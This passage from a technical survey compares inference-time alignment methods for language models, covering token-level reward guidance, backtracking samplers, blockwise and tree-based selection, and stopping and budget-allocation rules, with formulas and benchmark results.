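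In a later test, the learned scorer was less dependable than ARGS. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with greedy selection on newer 8-billion-parameter models in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. The table gives the average reward assigned by the guiding reward model. Rewards in rows with different language models are not on the same scale.

| Language model and dataset | No guidance | Controlled decoding | ARGS |
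|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3, Stanford Human Preferences | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.26 |
| Llama 3, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | No improvement | 1.87 |
| Llama 3, Stanford Human Preferences | 1.62 | No improvement | 2.97 |

On Llama 3, Wang and colleagues tried another reward model, more training data and different scorer architectures, but these changes raised the reward by at most a negligible 0.06. They suggest that the scorer did not generalise from its training prompts to the test prompts. ARGS avoids that failure because it has no scorer to train, but it took about 30 seconds per answer with ten candidates per token. Doubling the candidates to 20 nearly doubled the time without raising the reward.

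### Transfer Q*: letting an aligned model finish the answer

An expected reward under π_ref undervalues tokens that a better writer could exploit. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, therefore estimate each token's value with a model that someone has already aligned by training. At each position the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample k candidate tokens from the aligned model.
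2. Let the aligned model finish the answer after each candidate.
3. Score each finished answer with the reward model.
4. Sample the next token with probability proportional to the aligned model's probability times exp(score/α), where α sets the strength of guidance.

The reward model now scores only complete text. If the aligned model was trained with a different reward, the algorithm reweights each score by how much more likely its continuation would be under a model aligned to the target reward.

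With k = 10 and answers of 200 tokens, these continuations bring the total to about 199,000 generated tokens for one answer, roughly as many as drawing 1,000 complete answers would take.

Chakraborty and colleagues bound the shortfall in expected reward against the best possible policy by

β × KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) − α × h

where h is the total KL divergence, summed over tokens, between the guided policy and the aligned model. The theorem assumes that the aligned model is the exact solution π_β for the target reward, and that the decoder knows each token's average reward under the aligned model's continuations. The algorithm itself uses a single continuation for each of k sampled tokens. The shortfall is also measured by the reward model, so the theorem doesn't cover reward hacking.

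The first term bounds the shortfall of the aligned model alone, because reward minus the KL penalty is at least as high for π_β as for π_best. The second term is the improvement from guidance. At each token, the guided policy maximises value minus α times its divergence from the aligned model. Copying the aligned model would incur no penalty, so the gain in value must be at least as large as the penalty. With exact values, guidance therefore never lowers expected reward. The same argument applies to controlled decoding, with π_ref in place of the aligned model.

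The bound is usually weak numerically. π_best puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, so the KL term is the negative logarithm of that answer's probability under π_ref. For a 200-token answer in which each token has probability 0.5, the KL term is about 139. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shortfall cannot exceed 1, but the first term of the bound is below 1 only when β is below 0.0072. Even in the two-token example, with α = β = 1, the bound is about 1.3 and the actual shortfall is 0.26.

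A second theorem shows that the drift from π_ref is at most (1/β + L/α) × r_max when rewards lie between 0 and r_max. With β = 0.1, α = 1, r_max = 1 and L = 200, this limit is 210, compared with a limit of 3.86 for best-of-128.

GPT-4 compared the methods on 300 prompts in each of three settings. Transfer Q* won or tied 72% to 87% of comparisons against ARGS, 70% to 77% against the aligned model on its own, and 65% to 67% against controlled decoding. The last comparison used an approximation of controlled decoding without a trained scorer, because the original code was unavailable. ARGS started from the unaligned model, and when it started from the aligned one instead, Transfer Q* won or tied 68% to 74%. In another experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues treated best-of-n as the ideal and described Transfer Q* as narrowing the gap to it, a modest result for a method that generates so many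 tokens.

For a 200-token answer, the three designs compare as follows:

| Method | Needed beforehand | Tokens generated | Evaluations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, k = 10 | Reward model | 200 | 2,000 | None |
| Controlled decoding | Prefix scorer trained for the reward | 200 | 200 | Optimal for the tokenwise objective if values are exact |
| Transfer Q*, k = 10 | Reward model and aligned model | About 199,000 | 2,000 | Bounded shortfall if the aligned model is optimal and values are exact |

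All three need a reward model at some stage, unlike the token-level bandit of Shin and colleagues.

### How small errors add up

A token-level method uses its value estimates hundreds of times in one answer, so a slight bias in the same direction each time can take the answer far from the target. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with strings of the letters a, b and c. The reference model picks each letter with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c, so the correct policy picks a and b equally often. If the value estimate is 10% too high for every prefix that ends in a, the sampler picks a 52.4% of the time. The bias is hardly noticeable for one letter, but over 2,000 letters the sampler produces 1,048 a's on average instead of 1,000, a shift of more than two standard deviations.

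In general, if the relative error is ε, the distance between the two distributions grows at least in proportion to ε√L, until they have little in common. Every string in this example is still acceptable, so the error only reduces the variety of the outputs.

In their second example, errors in the value estimate lower the reward itself. Each token is 0 or 1, the reward is the share of 1s, and β = 1/L. The correct policy picks 1 about 73% of the time. A value estimate that lags by one token is never wrong by more than a factor of two, but it gives every candidate for the next position the same value. The sampler therefore matches π_ref and picks 1 only half the time.

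These errors are in exp(V*/β), which multiplies the probabilities, so the tolerance for errors in V* itself gets smaller as β does. When β = 0.1, a 10% error in the multiplier corresponds to an error of 0.0095 in V*.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up in this way if the estimates are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward. A scorer trained by regression has no reason to satisfy this condition. Estimates taken from an aligned model do, since the token rule can be rearranged to give

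V*(s, v) − V*(s) = β × log(π_β(v | s) / π_ref(v | s))

Any trained policy, substituted for π_β in this formula, gives the exact values for some reward, although perhaps not the intended one.

### Backtracking

The delayed estimate in the second example contains useful information that comes too late for a sampler that only moves forward. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, an algorithm that can also delete tokens. Write W(s) for the estimated average of exp(r/β) over continuations of s. Starting from an empty answer, each step does one of three things:

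1. With probability ½, change nothing.
2. Otherwise, append token v with weight π_ref(v | s) × W(s, v), as in ordinary guided sampling.
3. Or delete the last token, with weight W(s).

In the delayed example, when the walk moves from a prefix in the middle of the answer, it deletes the last token 65% of the time if that token was a 0 and 41% of the time if it was a 1. Bad tokens are therefore less likely to remain in the answer, even though the estimate could not prevent them from being generated.

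Errors in W largely cancel because overestimating W for a prefix makes the walk too likely to enter it from the shorter text, but also too likely to step back out. In the long run, the walk visits each complete answer in proportion to π_ref(y) × W(y). If W is exact for complete answers, which requires only scoring them with the reward model, this is the target distribution π_β, even if W is wrong for partial answers.

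Errors in the estimates for unfinished text do affect the running time. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the walk gets close to its long-run distribution in about L²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk may then be at an unfinished answer, so producing a complete one takes about L³ steps in total. For L = 200 tokens, that is about 8 million steps, compared with 200 for a sampler that never goes back. A known modification reduces the total to about L², or 40,000 steps.

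A second theorem requires the error to be small only on average over the target policy's answers, and does not need exact final scores. The algorithm then takes about L⁵ steps and guarantees only coverage, meaning that it gives most of the target policy's answers a probability not much lower than the target policy does. Drawing several answers from the algorithm and applying best-of-n then gives low regret. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a small mean squared error in the value estimates is not enough for any efficient algorithm, although Huang and colleagues' guarantees for whole-answer selection require only a small mean squared error in the reward.

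The experiments used simpler tasks than chat, all with pass-or-fail rewards, and stopped the walk at the first complete answer. On the a-b-c task with trained estimates, VGB stayed closer to the target than forward-only sampling, and its advantage grew with length. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths better, with an error of 70 against 92, but was no better on the types of test case or on variety. These gains mostly required extra computation. Backtracking is therefore a sound remedy for errors in the value estimates, but there is little evidence yet that it justifies the extra computation for long conversational answers. It is also designed to sample from the distribution defined by the reward model, so even a perfect version would reproduce the reward model's mistakes.

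### Stronger guidance and capped rewards

Reward hacking can occur in token-level guidance. Wang and colleagues ran greedy ARGS on Qwen3-8B at four strengths, with 1/β from 0.5 to 2, and had GPT-4 compare 300 answers at each strength with unguided ones. They saw no reward hacking at the lowest strength. As the strength increased, the average reward kept rising, but the guided answers' win-or-tie rate fell below 40%, meaning that GPT-4 preferred the unguided answer more than 60% of the time.

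Capping the reward helped. With a cap of 5, any token score above 5 counts as 5. Caps of 2 and 5 lowered the average reward but gave higher win-or-tie rates than uncapped ARGS at the larger strengths, and with a cap of 2 the hacking did not appear.

The token rule explains why. If scores lie between 0 and B, guidance can change the relative odds of two tokens by at most a factor of exp(B/β). At 1/β = 2, this factor is about 55 for B = 2 and 22,000 for B = 5. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the whole-answer policy π_β is at most of order B/β. ARGS applies the reward again at every token, so its total divergence can be larger.

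However, a cap also removes the differences among answers that score above it. With Qwen3 on the Stanford dataset, plain capping raised ARGS's average reward only from 3.26 to 3.29 and lowered controlled decoding's from 3.10 to 2.96, roughly the level without guidance.

Wang and colleagues therefore ask which reward between 0 and B, when used for guidance, gives the user the highest expected utility. They prove that the best choice gives B to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold varies by prompt and equals the resulting policy's average utility. In practice they use a smooth version, B × σ(a × (r − threshold)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and a sets its steepness. This raised the average reward in the same tests to 3.40 for ARGS and 3.37 for controlled decoding. With GPT-4 as the judge, the shaped versions won or tied against the originals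 59% to 75% of the time across all settings.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that the original reward model is the user's true utility. Wang and colleagues had two reward models, Skywork-Qwen and UltraRM-13B, rank the same ten answers to each prompt. The models disagreed on 40% of pairs and ranked the same answer first for only 20% of prompts.

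## Selecting among blocks, branches and partial responses

Choosing among whole answers can take many draws, while guiding every token relies on hundreds of value estimates whose errors can add up. Methods between these extremes generate a stretch of text, score it and decide what to keep before the answer is finished. They still score unfinished text, but only at certain points instead of at every token.

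### Blockwise best-of-n

Mudgal and colleagues trained prefix scorers, which are models that predict the final reward from unfinished text, and proposed blockwise best-of-n as a second use for them. The method draws n continuations of B tokens each from π_ref, scores them, appends the highest-scoring one to the answer and repeats until the answer ends. If B is the full length of the answer, this is ordinary best-of-n.

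For a 300-token answer, 16 whole samples and 4 samples per 30-token block compare as follows:

| | Best-of-16 | 4 samples per block |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 16 × 300 = 4,800 | 10 × 4 × 30 = 1,200 |
| Evaluations | 16 | 40 |
| Tokens the scorer reads if it starts afresh each time | 4,800 | 6,600 |
| KL divergence at most | 1.84 | 6.36 |
| Largest possible rise in an answer's probability | 16-fold | About a million-fold |

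The blockwise method generates a quarter of the tokens because it draws 4 samples at a time instead of 16. The block length does not affect the number of tokens generated, but shorter blocks require more evaluations. A scorer that stores its earlier computation needs to read only the 1,200 new tokens. Blocks also reduce the wait for the first words, since the software can show the first 30 tokens as soon as it has chosen the first block.

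The KL limit in the table comes from a theorem by Beirami and colleagues:

KL(blockwise policy ‖ π_ref) ≤ (expected number of blocks) × (log n − (n − 1)/n)

Choosing each block is a best-of-n problem, so the whole-answer bound on divergence applies to each choice, and the divergences of successive choices add up. The resulting bound holds for any scorer, even a poor one. With n = 4 and ten blocks, it is 10 × 0.636 = 6.36. The whole-answer bound is that large only at about n = 1,575.

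Beirami and colleagues also state that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and drift using an n one-tenth as large. At that rate, 4 samples per block would match 40 whole answers, which would take 12,000 tokens. The claim is empirical, and the theorem does not establish it, since the bound for the ten blocks is more than twice the bound of 2.71 for best-of-40.

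*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result. On 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF, choosing among four blocks of 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward across several objectives than choosing among 16 whole answers of 256 tokens. The experiment matched the methods on length but not on drift, so it supports the saving in tokens but not the full claim.

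The best-of-n guarantees for imperfect reward models are too weak to be useful when selecting among blocks. Choosing among four blocks ten times can make an answer 4¹⁰ times as likely, so the limit on the reward model's average error rises from √(nε²) for best-of-n to 1,024ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, that limit guarantees nothing once ε exceeds 0.001.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also analyses blocks, assuming that tokens are independent and that the reward is an average of per-token rewards. Then a high-scoring block is always good for the whole answer, because it has no effect on what follows. This is not guaranteed in real text, where a block can affect later tokens.

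### Dropping weak answers early

Best-of-n completes even the answers that start badly. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, proposed stopping them partway. An answer takes up more memory on a graphics processor (GPU) as it grows, so a batch that just fits when complete leaves much of the memory empty at the start. Speculative rejection fills that space:

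1. Start far more answers than the GPU could finish, for example 5,000.
2. When the memory is nearly full, score every unfinished answer with an ordinary reward model.
3. Stop the lowest-scoring fraction α and continue the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as memory fills again, and finally return the completed answer with the highest score.

In one example, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that then scored below the eventual winner would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. Nobody knows that cutoff in advance, so the algorithm stops a fixed fraction α of the answers, those with the lowest scores. A larger α saves time but lowers the final score.

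On AlpacaFarm prompts, with Llama-3-8B and a Mistral-7B reward model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs (n between 1,920 and 3,840) to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU in similar time. The gain was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers allow fewer rounds of rejection. Software differences may also explain part of the gap, because best-of-n ran on a standard library function while speculative rejection had its own efficient inference system.

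Sun and colleagues then used GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers from three models with best-of-120 answers. With α = 0.5, speculative rejection won 69% of comparisons for Mistral-7B, 74% for Llama-3-8B and 56% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Best-of-3,840 won 76%, 59% and 53%, so speculative rejection did better on both Llama models and worse on Mistral-7B, while using less compute. Sun and colleagues do not prove a guarantee.

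In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) discard weak candidates partway through each step of a mathematical solution. After the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a step, they score all candidates with a process reward model, which is trained to score intermediate steps. They drop most of the candidates, complete the rest and branch from those. With 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on three sets of problems, this used 1.4 to 9 times less computation than scoring completed steps, with similar accuracy.

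They also bound the chance of dropping the best of m candidates:

(m − 1) × exp(−Δ² / (4σ²))

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any rival's, and σ is the size of the noise. With 16 candidates, a gap of 5σ limits the risk to 2.9%, but at 3σ the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. The gap is tiny when several candidates are almost equally good. The theorem also assumes that expected partial scores rank the candidates in the same order as expected final scores, which rules out a solution that starts poorly and ends well. The abstract describes the risk as falling exponentially with the length generated, but the formula implies this only if Δ²/σ² grows in proportion to that length.

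### Branching from good openings

Speculative rejection does not replace the answers it drops. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the freed computation to draw more continuations of the better openings. In its standard set-up for 384-token answers, the method draws 128 openings of 96 tokens, keeps the best 32 and draws four continuations of each. It prunes and branches twice more, then uses a reward model to choose among the 128 complete answers. This generates as many tokens as best-of-128, so the method can save tokens only by using a smaller n.

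TreeBoN scores unfinished text with a second language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each token, TreeBoN divides the token's probability under the DPO model by its probability under the original model and takes the logarithm. If the DPO model is ideally trained, the sum of these logarithms tracks the exact value V* of the text so far. Qiu and colleagues give later tokens less weight, so this relation no longer holds. The weighting made little difference in their test on 384-token answers, where the win rate was 62.1% with it and 61.5% without.

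The experiments used models from the Llama 3 8B family, with GPT-4 as the judge and 100 prompts from each dataset. TreeBoN won roughly 60% to 65% of comparisons with best-of-128 at equal computation. With n = 8, which used about 6% of the computation, it won 55%, less than two standard errors above an even split. When an ordinary reward model was used for pruning, TreeBoN had only a very slight advantage over best-of-n. The gains therefore depend on a suitable DPO model, and TreeBoN has no formal guarantee.

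On GSM8K, where a process reward model scored the solutions, TreeBoN's advantage over best-of-128 depended on the length limit. TreeBoN solved 51.0% of problems with a limit of 192 tokens, compared with 43.7% for best-of-128, but with 384 tokens it solved 95.7%, compared with 97.3%. The tree search probably helped mainly by finding solutions short enough to fit within 192 tokens.

### Resampling one segment at a time

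Cascade reward sampling, or CARDS, works on a single answer and retries each segment until one passes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, end a segment where the model becomes uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy

H = −sum over tokens v of π_ref(v | text so far) × log π_ref(v | text so far)

High entropy often marks the start of a new unit of meaning, so cutting there should give the reward model a more complete piece of text. Segments also have a length limit, for example 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model scores the whole text up to the end of the segment, and CARDS accepts the segment with probability

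min(1, exp((score − threshold)/β))

CARDS always accepts a segment that scores at or above the threshold. With β = 0.5, it accepts a segment that scores 1 below the threshold 14% of the time. If it rejects a segment, it draws another from the same point. The threshold rises steadily towards a target reward as the answer gets longer.

Li and colleagues measured the cost of 128-token answers on HH-RLHF. In each cell, the first figure is for Llama-7B and the second for Mistral-7B:

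| Method | Tokens generated per answer | Reward-model calls per answer | Minutes per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 / 2,560 | 20 / 20 | 235 / 237 |
| ARGS | 128 / 128 | 5,120 / 5,120 | 239 / 244 |
| TreeBoN | 856 / 593 | 45 / 33 | 96 / 63 |
| CARDS | 833 / 548 | 39 / 27 | 76 / 48 |

CARDS took 68% less time than best-of-20 on Llama-7B and 80% less on Mistral-7B. GPT-4 also scored the answers from CARDS slightly higher on average. The usual proof that rejection sampling reproduces its target distribution does not apply to CARDS, because CARDS replaces the maximum score with an adjustable threshold and V* with a reward model.

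Qiu and colleagues found less favourable results when they gave each method about as many tokens as best-of-16. Against best-of-16, CARDS won 51.0% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 49.7% at 384, while TreeBoN won 63.2% and 55.2%. Speculative rejection won 49.7% and 48.8%, but it started only 19 answers and dropped 30% of them, so the test did not use the very large initial batch that is its main advantage.

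When segments vary in length, a server that handles many users at once has to wait for the longest segment in a batch before scoring. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks every K tokens, however confident the model is. In the abstract of an earlier version, Quamar and colleagues reported win rates on six models that were up to 4.3 percentage points above DPO's and close to those of best-of-n.

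The revised version measures speed on a single GPU with 64 requests at a time. With K = 15, STARS produced 185 accepted tokens per second, compared with 120.5 for CARDS and 210 for unguided sampling. But CARDS had higher win-or-tie rates against the unguided model on 300 HH-RLHF prompts, with 64.5% for Llama-7B and 69.8% for Mistral-7B, compared with 60.2% and 64.5% for STARS. In the speed test, the win rates were 51.5% for CARDS and 51.2% for STARS, so neither showed a clear improvement over unguided sampling.

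STARS formally guarantees only that each rejection wastes at most K tokens, which does not limit the number of rejections. Quamar and colleagues contrast this with CARDS, which wastes an average of 45.2 tokens per rejection. That average would be impossible with the 32-token segment limit that Li and colleagues suggest, so Quamar and colleagues apparently ran CARDS without it.

### When partial scores mislead

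Early scores can be weak evidence of the final score. In a simple model from Cheshmi and colleagues, each token adds an independent random amount to the score, so the correlation between the score after τ tokens and the final score after L tokens is √(τ/L). For a 300-token answer, the correlation is 0.32 after the first 30-token block and 0.71 halfway through. It reaches 0.8 after 64% of the answer.

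The measured correlations were higher, above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. But these compare a partial step with the same step once complete, so they do not show that the solution will be correct.

The evidence on whether ordinary reward models can score partial responses is mixed. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between the scores of their entropy-based segments and those of full answers. For answers longer than 128 tokens, Qiu and colleagues found little correlation between the score a third of the way through and the final score, even when the partial text ended at a natural break. The two results may be compatible, since Li and colleagues' CARDS experiments used answers of at most 128 tokens. Sun and colleagues found a substantial correlation on longer answers, but they scored them after 256 tokens and note that the correlation probably varies by prompt.

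Accuracy also depends on where the text is cut. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested this on mathematics with a process reward model. Accuracy was 79.9% when the method scored text at blank lines between steps, 77.2% when it scored every 128 tokens and 73.0% every 64 tokens. The 64-token blocks gave the most frequent checks, but they may have done worst because they often cut sentences or equations in half. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) nevertheless reports that fixed-length segments are good enough with process reward models.

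A wrong choice is also hard to correct in blockwise best-of-n, CARDS and STARS, because every later block has to continue from the accepted text. If each of ten choices has a 5% chance of keeping a block that no continuation can repair, about 40% of answers will contain such a block. With whole-answer sampling, a bad opening ruins only one of the n candidates. Resampling does not always solve this, because the model may be unable to generate a good continuation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* limits the number of attempts, then accepts the best segment found, even if it is poor.

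Keeping several branches gives some protection against early scoring errors, but the branches can be closely related. In TreeBoN's standard set-up, the 128 final answers may all descend from two of the original openings, so an early error can still affect all of them. The backtracking sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues avoids this by deleting text it has already accepted, but it takes many more steps.

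## Bandit and stopping methods that choose among whole responses

A developer using best-of-n must decide how many answers to draw for each prompt, how to divide a fixed amount of computation among prompts, and where the reward model comes from. Bandit methods can make each decision from data while still choosing among complete answers. Stopping rules and budget allocation save draws but take the reward model's scores as given, so its errors remain. Only methods that learn the reward from users' comparisons can correct those errors.

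### When to stop sampling

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat sampling as a case of Pandora's Box, a problem that Martin Weitzman solved in the late 1970s. A player faces closed boxes with random rewards and pays a cost c to open each one. The player can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far, and aims to maximize that reward minus the total cost. In text generation, opening a box means sampling a response, and the reward is the reward model's score for that response.

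If the best score so far is m, another draw with score v improves on it by max(v − m, 0). The average improvement shrinks as m rises. The fair cap τ is the score at which another draw is only just worth its cost:

average of max(v − τ, 0) = c

The optimal rule is to stop at the first answer that scores at least τ. Until then, the expected gain from another draw exceeds the sample cost. Once an answer scores above τ, further draws are no longer worth their sample cost, because the best score never falls. The decision to stop therefore doesn't depend on how many answers have already been drawn. The rule also provides the threshold that developers must choose themselves in rewind-and-repeat, a similar method by Beirami and colleagues.

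Suppose the scores follow an exponential distribution with mean μ. The average improvement over τ is then μ exp(−τ/μ), so τ = μ log(μ/c). With μ = 1 and c = 0.01, the fair cap is log 100, or 4.61. One answer in 100 passes it, so the rule takes 100 draws on average, which cost 1. An answer that passes scores 5.61 on average, which leaves a net payoff of 4.61. The best fixed number of draws is also 100, but its net payoff is lower:

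| Rule | Average draws | Average score | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 5.19 | 4.19 |
| Stop at 4.61 (the fair cap) | 100 | 5.61 | 4.61 |
| Stop at 4.19 | 66 | 5.19 | 4.53 |

Best-of-100 keeps sampling after an early success and stops at 100 draws even if none has succeeded. The fair-cap rule finishes within 69 draws half the time but needs more than 299 draws 5% of the time. In the last row, a slightly lower threshold matches the average score of best-of-100 with 34% fewer draws.

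This calculation assumes that the distribution of scores is known. In practice it differs from prompt to prompt, and the method has to learn it from the same draws that it is trying to save. The algorithm of Kalayci and colleagues, UCB Pandora's Box, uses the optimism principle of UCB1. After each draw it computes an upper confidence bound on the fair cap, and it stops once the best score exceeds that bound. An error in the estimate therefore tends to make it sample for too long rather than stop too early. For exponential scores, the bound is

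m̂(1 + w) × log(m̂(1 + w)/c), where w = min(½, √((6/n) log(2n(n + 1)/δ)))

Here m̂ is the average score so far, n is the number of draws, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound ever fails. If the mean score is at least e (about 2.7) times the cost, the algorithm's expected shortfall against Weitzman's rule is at most on the order of the mean score, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers only runs in which the confidence bound holds throughout.

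The guarantee is loose at realistic sample sizes. In the example with δ = 0.05, w stays at ½ for about the first 370 draws, so even with a perfectly accurate average the algorithm would require a score of 7.5 instead of 4.61. In about four out of five runs, it would still be sampling after 370 draws, at a total sampling cost of 3.7.

### The practical stopping rule

The version that Kalayci and colleagues tested uses narrower confidence bounds, and it first deals with the problem that reward scores have different scales on different prompts. It takes the 99th percentile of a prompt's scores as a benchmark κ and converts each score v into an acceptance rate:

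min(1, 2/(1 + exp(κ − v)))

An answer at or above the benchmark has an acceptance rate of 1, and one that scores a point below it, 0.54. Answers above the benchmark get no extra credit, so searching for them brings no benefit under this rule. Since the benchmark is also unknown, the algorithm estimates it by fitting an exponential curve to the exponentiated scores above the median. The formal guarantee does not cover this fitted version.

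The experiments used 100 prompts each from AlpacaFarm and HH-RLHF, four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. For each combination, Kalayci and colleagues generated 960 answers per prompt and replayed them in 100 random orders. The adaptive rule needed fewer answers than best-of-n with a fixed n to reach the same average acceptance rate. At target rates of 0.75 and above it needed 15% to 35% fewer, and the saving was largest for the strictest targets. When both methods drew the same number of answers on average, the adaptive rule's answer scored higher in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, with ties counting half.

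All these results use the reward model's own scores. If half of the answers that pass the threshold are overrated, half of the returned answers will be too, however well the algorithm estimates the fair cap. Drawing fewer responses does not help much, because the rule still selects for the same high scores as best-of-n.

*BEACON* (2025) uses Bayesian learning to estimate the value of another draw, without training an auxiliary model, and stops early when a prompt's scores are consistent. Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026), in *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling*, set n with hand-written rules based on features such as the prompt's length and apparent difficulty. On two mathematics datasets, their controller used 1.4% to 14.5% fewer samples than always drawing eight answers. Accuracy fell from 31.5% to 29.7% in the case with the largest saving. The rules are easy to inspect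 but have no formal guarantee.

### When waiting has a cost

Drawing one answer at a time gives a stopping rule the most information, but the draws can't run in parallel as they do in best-of-n. A rule that halves the number of draws can still make the user wait many times longer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) therefore allow only two batches in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. The best score in the first batch and the time that batch took determine whether to draw a second batch and how large to make it.

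The method converts scores to percentiles of the prompt's own score distribution, so 0.9 means that the answer beats 90% of fresh draws. If the best answer so far is at percentile u, the expected improvement from k more draws is

k/(k + 1) − u + u^(k+1)/(k + 1)

Suppose u = 0.9 and each answer carries a penalty of 0.001. The best second batch has 27 answers, which improve the percentile by 0.066 on average and carry a total penalty of 0.027, leaving a gain of 0.039. If each second of waiting carries a penalty of 0.005 and the batch size does not affect the wait, the second batch is worth drawing only if it will take less than 7.8 seconds. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy and the next batch will be slow too, so the method is more likely to stop.

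The true percentile u is unknown. Jacobson and colleagues found that the exponential fit of Kalayci and colleagues tends to overestimate u, which makes the rule stop too often. They correct the estimate with a regression, which must be fitted in advance on other prompts that each have many scored answers. Because the method works with percentiles, a developer can use the same costs per answer and per second for different tasks.

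The method was tested by simulation on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, with an average latency of 5 seconds. The table gives the percentage of total cost saved at the average percentile reached by best-of-40. Total cost counts answers and waiting time, and negative numbers mean the method cost more than best-of-40.

| Cost of one second | Part of latency that grows with batch size | Ignoring the first batch's latency | Using it |
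|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not relevant | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 answers | None | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 10 answers | Half | −0.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 answers | All | 10.3 | 14.0 |
| 100 answers | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 answers | Half | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 answers | All | 9.9 | 28.2 |

When waiting carries no penalty, the saving is 10.1%. It would be 25.0% if the exact percentile were known, and 48.75% if the method could also draw responses one at a time. When the penalty for waiting is high and the server can run a whole batch in parallel, the saving is almost zero, because one large batch is already close to the best plan. The savings are large only when bigger batches take proportionally longer.

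Even these figures come from favourable conditions. The simulated latencies varied widely, with a standard deviation twice the mean, and the first batch's latency predicted the second's exactly. Jacobson and colleagues did not test the method on a live server.

### Dividing a budget among prompts

A developer with many prompts to answer can also move draws from easy prompts to hard ones. In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2025) treat each prompt as an arm, and pulling an arm draws one more answer to that prompt. Their goal is to get at least one correct answer to as many prompts as possible within a total budget. An algorithm that looked for the arm with the highest average reward would instead keep returning to the easiest prompts.

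The basic version works by elimination:

1. Start with every prompt on the active list.
2. Draw one new answer to each active prompt and score it.
3. Remove a prompt from the list once one of its answers reaches a threshold score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty or the budget runs out, and return the best-scoring answer to each prompt.

Within each round the draws can run in parallel, so this costs less waiting time than stopping one prompt at a time.

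A second version uses upper confidence bounds, as UCB1 does, to choose which active prompts to try next. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, this version behaves the same as elimination, because every prompt still active has produced only wrong answers.

Let p_x be the probability that a single answer to prompt x is correct. Zuo and Zhu prove that, to answer every prompt correctly with high probability, elimination needs a total budget of about

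sum over prompts x of 1/p_x

up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do substantially better. Giving every prompt the same number of draws requires at least about the number of prompts times the largest 1/p_x, since every prompt then gets as many draws as the hardest one needs.

For example, take 90 easy prompts with p_x = 0.5 and 10 hard ones with p_x = 0.02. Elimination needs 90 × 2 + 10 × 50 = 680 draws on average, and 1,000 draws are enough more than 95% of the time. If every prompt gets the same number of draws, a 95% chance of solving them all takes 262 draws per prompt, or 26,200 in total. Zuo and Zhu also show that measuring difficulty in a separate first stage is wasteful, because that stage gives easy prompts as many draws as hard ones.

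The theorem assumes that an answer reaches the threshold if and only if it is correct. In the experiments, the gains were much smaller when a reward model had to identify the correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Zuo and Zhu measured the share of problems that received at least one correct answer. With Llama-3.1-8B and an average of 8 draws per problem, elimination and its variants raised this share by up to 11.1 percentage points compared with giving every problem the same number of draws. But when a process reward model had to pick the answer to return, accuracy with the same language model rose by only 1.4 points at an average of 16 draws. On the 30 competition problems of AIME25, the corresponding gains for Qwen3-4B were 10.8 points and 3.3 points (one problem).

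LiveCodeBench questions involve predicting what a piece of code will do, and running the code shows whether an answer is right. The method can thus return a correct answer whenever it has drawn one, and accuracy rose by 6.5 to 10.0 points in the reported comparisons. Allocating samples across prompts is therefore most useful where answers are easy to check.

When the reward model is unreliable, elimination can perform worst on the hardest prompts. If correct answers to a prompt come up 0.5% of the time and wrong answers that pass the threshold come up 1% of the time, the first answer to pass, which removes the prompt from the list, is wrong two times in three. A larger budget makes it more likely that some answer passes, but it doesn't make the first passing answer more likely to be right.

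The model may be unable to solve some prompts, and elimination keeps drawing responses to them until the budget runs out. Zuo and Zhu tested this on the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-1B had failed to solve in 16 tries. Plain elimination did poorly, and a variant that favours prompts with more varied answers did better. The model's attempts at problems it couldn't solve were often incomplete or badly formatted, while problems it could eventually solve produced a wider range of proper answers. Capping the number of draws per prompt also limits the waste.

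### Learning the reward from comparisons

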